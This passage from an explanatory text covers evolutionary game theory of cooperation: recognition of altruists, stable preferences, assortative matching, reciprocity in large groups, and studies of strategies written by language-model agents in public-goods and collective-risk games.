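| Nearly everyone | 0.60 |
| Half | 0.67 |
| A tenth | 0.86 |
| One in a hundred | 0.98 |

Rare altruists must judge others almost perfectly to spread, because nearly everyone they meet is selfish, which gives them many chances to help the wrong person and few to receive help. With an accuracy of q = 0.8, altruists spread only if they make up more than a sixth of the population, an invasion threshold much like tit for tat's. If they guess (q = 0.5), they help half of the people they meet and always earn 0.5 less than selfish players.

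Altruists benefit more from occasionally knowing a partner's motives for certain than from getting weak evidence in every meeting. Suppose players see each other's type perfectly in 5% of meetings and learn nothing in the rest, and altruists help only when they see another altruist. Altruists then earn 0.1x on average and selfish players earn nothing, so altruists have the advantage however rare they are.

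Selfish players could also evolve to look like altruists. In a population of altruists, a selfish player that is mistaken for an altruist as often as real altruists are recognised would earn 3q, while the altruists earn 2q. Altruists therefore need to recognise each other by signs that are hard to display without altruistic motives. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, which examines the economist Robert Frank's work on this problem, argues that the proximate causes of behaviour often affect whether such markers remain stable. For example, an involuntary emotional expression is harder to copy than a badge.

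### Motives that others can see

Economists have studied this problem by letting preferences evolve while selection acts only on payoffs. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, traces this approach to Frank and to Güth and Yaari (1992). Much of the early work assumed that players meet at random and know each other's preferences.

Under these assumptions, a player can benefit from preferences that do not match its own payoff, because others adjust to them. In one of Alger's examples, two people fish in the same lake. If one puts in effort x and the other y, the first earns

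(10 − y/2)x − x²

so each person's effort makes the other's less productive. Two people who maximise their own payoffs each put in 4 units and earn 16. Now suppose one of them is spiteful and tries to maximise its own payoff minus half of the other's. It puts in 4.52 units. The other person knows this and cuts back to 3.87. The spiteful player earns 16.02 and its partner 14.98, so spite can spread from a few copies. It also lowers payoffs as it spreads, since two players this spiteful earn only 14.81 each. If selection acts on the weight that players give to a partner's payoff, the stable weight is −0.2.

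The result reverses when one player's effort makes the other's more productive, as in teamwork. If the minus sign before y/2 is changed to a plus, the stable weight is one third. Two players with this weight earn 46.9 each, compared with 44.4 for two selfish ones. Visible regard for others helps a player here because it commits them to working harder, which gives their partner a reason to work harder too.

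In a one-shot donation game, the same kind of regard for a partner earns nothing, because a selfish partner does best by keeping what it has, whatever it knows about the other player's motives. The altruists in the earlier example could succeed only because their regard depended on what kind of partner they had.

Regard can also depend on how a partner behaves. *A theory for the evolution of other-regard integrating proximate and ultimate perspectives* (Akçay and colleagues, 2009) models an interaction in two stages. Players first respond to each other while pursuing their objectives, and selection then acts on those objectives according to the payoffs they produced. In the paper's example, as Alger describes it, a player who gives x loses x² and its partner gains √x. Selfish players would give nothing. The players in the model instead maximise their own payoff multiplied by a power of the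 partner's payoff. This makes them want to give more when the partner gives more, so a player with more regard for its partner gets more back. The stable power works out to about 0.32. Each player then gets 0.40, compared with the 0.47 each would get if they maximised their total payoff.

Players in this model reveal their motives through their responses, so they need some back-and-forth before the outcome is final. A single meeting between strangers may not allow this.

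### Motives that stay hidden

In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) varied how often players could see each other's preferences. Players met at random, the game had a finite number of moves, and almost any preferences could arise. When players always saw each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes could be stable. Newcomers who were indifferent between all outcomes could upset an inefficient one because they matched the residents' play against residents but cooperated with each other, and so earned more on average. When preferences were hidden, every strict Nash equilibrium was stable, including mutual defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

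Even a small chance of seeing a partner's preferences could make an inefficient equilibrium unstable. But Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that all strict equilibria remain stable if the signal about a partner's preferences is almost uninformative, however often players receive it. Likewise, in the one-shot example, altruists can invade with a perfect signal in 5% of meetings, but not with an unreliable signal in every meeting.

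Alger describes a general result for large populations whose members meet at random and cannot see each other's preferences. In these populations, a preference for maximising one's own payoff is stable against any preference that would lead to different behaviour. Others cannot respond to a motive they do not see, so an altruist gives something up and gets nothing in return. Small populations can be an exception, because a single newcomer may make up a large enough share of the population to change how everyone else plays.

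### When like meets like

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, kept preferences hidden but dropped the assumption that players meet at random. Players with the same preferences may be more likely to meet each other. This can happen because relatives interact, or because people deal mostly with others from the same place, school or religion, from whom they may have learned their values. The index of assortativity, r, is the chance that a player of a rare type meets another player of that type. It is 0 under random matching and 1 if players meet only their own type.

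Selection then favours players who maximise

(1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

where π(x, y) is a player's payoff from playing x against y. The first part is ordinary self-interest. The second is what the player would earn if its partner played x too, so it measures whether a strategy would be good if everyone followed it. Alger and Weibull call κ the degree of morality, and they prove that the stable degree equals r.

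In the donation game, such a player helps if κ is greater than c/b. Helping therefore spreads if r > c/b, which is Hamilton's rule for help between relatives. When b = 3 and c = 1, r must be greater than one third, so full siblings, with an r of one half for an inherited trait, would meet the condition. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, Alger and Weibull's 2012 draft of *Homo Moralis* shows that cooperation increases gradually with κ. Players always defect if κ is at most one quarter and always cooperate if it is at least two thirds. Between these values they mix the two moves, and when κ is one half they cooperate two thirds of the time.

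These preferences are stable because a mutant that plays differently earns less. A rare mutant meets its own kind with probability r and residents otherwise, and the residents already play the strategy that would earn a mutant the most under those conditions.

This motive differs slightly from altruism, because the player considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does and gives no weight to the partner's actual payoff. In the donation game, an altruist who gives the partner's payoff a weight of κ helps under the same condition, but in a stag hunt the two kinds of player can behave differently. Suppose hunting hare always earns 1, and hunting stag earns 3 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. Players who reason this way with κ above one third always hunt stag. Altruists can instead settle on an equilibrium in which everyone chooses between stag and hare at random, and Alger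 shows that mutants who always hunt stag can invade that population.

| Work | Do players see motives? | Who meets whom? | What selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Güth and Yaari, and much early work | Yes | Random | Often something other than self-interest, depending on the game |
| Akçay and colleagues | Through responses | Random in the basic model | Regard for others, if it leads partners to give more |
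| Dekel and colleagues | Always, sometimes or never | Random | Efficient play if always seen, strict Nash equilibria if never seen |
| Alger and Weibull | No | Like may meet like | A degree of morality equal to r |

Assortative matching can also make up for poor recognition, and vice versa. In the one-shot example, rare altruists earn more than selfish players if q > (1 − r)/(1 + r). Under random matching, their recognition would have to be perfect. The required accuracy falls to about 0.82 if they meet their own kind 10% of the time, about 0.67 at 20%, and 0.5, the accuracy of guessing, at one third.

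### Why reciprocity weakens in large groups

In a public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it. The total contributed is multiplied by k and split equally among all n players, including those who contributed nothing. With k = 2, everyone earns 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But a contributor gets back only k/n from their own unit, which is 0.5 in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64.

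A contributor can still make a net gain over many rounds if its example leads others to contribute. It has to influence more of them in a larger group.

| | Group of 4 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the contributor on one unit | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Extra contributions by others needed to break even | 1 | 31 |
| Chance that a reciprocator meets no defector in its group, if 90% of the population reciprocate | 73% | 0.1% |
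| Chance of at least one mistake in a round, with 1% noise | 4% | 47% |

Boyd and Richerson (1988), in *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups*, studied players who contribute only if enough others did so in the previous round. They found that the conditions for such reciprocity to evolve become extremely restrictive as groups grow. A strict reciprocator stops as soon as one player defects, so it can rarely cooperate for long in a large group. A tolerant one keeps contributing but lets a few defectors benefit at its expense. Tit for tat avoids this tradeoff in pairs because its retaliation falls only on the defector.

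Clustering, which lets tit for tat spread among defectors, also helps less in groups, because enough reciprocators have to be in the same group to keep contributions going. Boyd and colleagues (2014) write that it is unclear whether the low levels of genetic assortment found in structured populations can support conditional cooperation in larger groups. They also point out that reciprocity is very rare in other group-living vertebrates, and that among people, third parties often enforce reciprocity even between pairs.

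### Hundreds of language-model agents

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and colleagues (2026) tested group size with strategies written by language models. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies with either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude, and had each model turn its strategies into code. Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games, all lasting 20 rounds:

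- **Public goods.** This is the game above, with k = 2.
- **Collective risk.** Each player keeps one unit or gives it up to prevent a disaster. If at least half the group gives, everyone receives 2.
- **Common pool.** Players harvest a shared resource that grows back. Intensive harvesting brings twice as much as restrained harvesting in that round, but if everyone harvests intensively when the resource is full, they destroy it for good.

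The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with one model and one attitude. In every generation, users played four games in random groups, compared their average success with that of a random peer, and copied the peer's model and attitude with a probability given by the Fermi rule. Those who switched drew a new strategy from the matching set. Occasional mutations changed a user's model or attitude. The researchers ran the simulation for 2,000 generations and repeated it 100 times for each game and group size.

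The table gives averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is on a scale from the lowest possible total payoff (0%) to the highest (100%).

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

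In the collective-risk game, selection left the large groups at 23% of welfare, no better off than if nobody had tried to prevent the disaster. Welfare is already 24% when all 64 players keep their units, because the lowest possible total occurs when the group falls one contributor short and many players give up their unit for nothing.

The most typical Collective strategy that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote for the public goods game starts by contributing and continues while at least half the group contributes. If fewer than half contribute, it defects until contributions recover. When every member follows this rule, contributions that fall below half never recover, because each member is waiting for the others to contribute first.

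Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection helps cooperation in small groups, since some groups of four will consist entirely of Collective users and do very well. This may be only part of the explanation, because playing 16 games per generation instead of four hardly changed the results, though it should average out such lucky groupings. Conditional strategies probably matter too, because one contributor can keep three others contributing more easily than it can keep 63.

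Small groups were not always safe. When users responded four times as strongly to differences in success, welfare in the four-player public goods game fell from 65% to 49%, and the share of Collective users fell from 40% to 18%. But in the four-player common-pool game, stronger selection raised welfare from 91% to 94%, even though only 12% of users remained Collective. Most users had adopted Gemini's Selfish strategies, which in small groups harvest little enough to preserve the resource. The attitude in the prompt therefore does not reliably predict how much harm a strategy does.

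The study also made cooperation difficult by design. Players were anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, so no strategy could reward or punish a particular player. Players could not communicate, and each strategy stayed fixed during a game, although it could respond to earlier rounds. Real users might also stay with a model out of habit or because switching is inconvenient.

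As groups grew in the public goods game, the return on a contribution also fell from 0.5 to 0.03, because k stayed at 2. Raising k to 32 in the groups of 64 would keep the return at 0.5 and show how much of the decline in cooperation comes from the difficulty of reciprocating in a large group. The results so far apply to shared resources where users gain little from their own restraint, such as an online service that slows down when too many automated agents use it.

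### Large groups and large populations

Even in a fixed group, a larger surrounding population can help cooperators. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five newer or similar models play a collective-risk game in groups of six. Each player started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed less than 120 in total, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining units with probability p.

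Within a group, whoever contributes less always has a higher expected payoff, unless the group misses its target and disaster is certain. Suppose the probability of disaster after a missed target is p = 0.9, and five players contribute their fair share of 20 while the sixth contributes 18. The group misses its target by 2, so the sixth player can expect 2.2 units and the others 2.0. The sixth player does best in its group, but players in a group where everyone contributed 20 keep 20 each.

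When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, and groups succeeded less often. When 30 agents mixed at random in groups of six, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high. The results differed because only the larger population allowed successful groups to be compared with failed ones.

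This is consistent with the result for groups of 64, because each player's contribution can decide the outcome in a group of six that aims for exactly 120, but rarely does in a group of 64.

Huynh and colleagues also found reason to doubt that the models contributed out of concern for the group. Four of the five contributed even when there was no risk of catastrophe and contributing helped nobody. Most models did this less when told that only their own payoff mattered. They seem to have defaulted to splitting the target equally, which the original prompt hinted at twice.

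### Reputation, partner choice and sanctions

*Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) showed that selection can favour helping those who have helped others, even if the same two individuals never meet again. A person's reputation for helping need only reflect what they did, not their motives.

A simple version shows how much information this takes. Suppose everyone helps unless they identify their partner as a defector, and they identify defectors with probability v. Helpers earn b − c from each other, while a rare defector earns (1 − v)b. Defectors therefore cannot invade if v > c/b, which is one third when b = 3 and c = 1. This is lower than the 0.60 accuracy that altruists needed earlier because these players never mistake a helper for a defector. False accusations would raise the threshold, and disagreements about who deserves help can destroy cooperation,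 as the Bayesian Reciprocator's trouble with misread moves showed.

Reputation can also let members of a large group retaliate only against those who don't contribute. Someone who saves 0.97 by not contributing in a group of 64 loses 3 if a later partner refuses to help for that reason, and the rest of the group loses nothing. The partner needs a record of who contributed, which the anonymous agents in the study of hundreds did not have. The Donor Game offers some evidence that language models can use such records, though only some of its populations became cooperative.

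Partner choice works by raising r. If cooperators can leave defectors and find one another, they get more of the benefits of their own cooperation and need less accuracy. Choosing well still requires some information about potential partners. When only some players can choose, they may use that power to extort others, as in the experiment described earlier.

Sanctions can target a free rider without ending everyone's contributions. Fehr and Gächter (2000) found in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* that members of four-person groups contributed much more when they could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Language models do not always use such sanctions well, as Gemini's populations showed in the Donor Game.

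Imposing sanctions also lowers the punishers' own payoffs. In a group of 64, a fine of 1 is enough to make free riding unprofitable. If imposing it takes a third of a unit, split equally among the other 63 members, each loses about 0.005. A member who contributes but leaves the fining to others avoids that loss, so selection weakly disfavors punishers. Once free riding has disappeared, punishers and other contributors earn the same, and the punishers' share of the population can drift down until free riding is profitable again, much as tit for tat can give way to unconditional cooperation.
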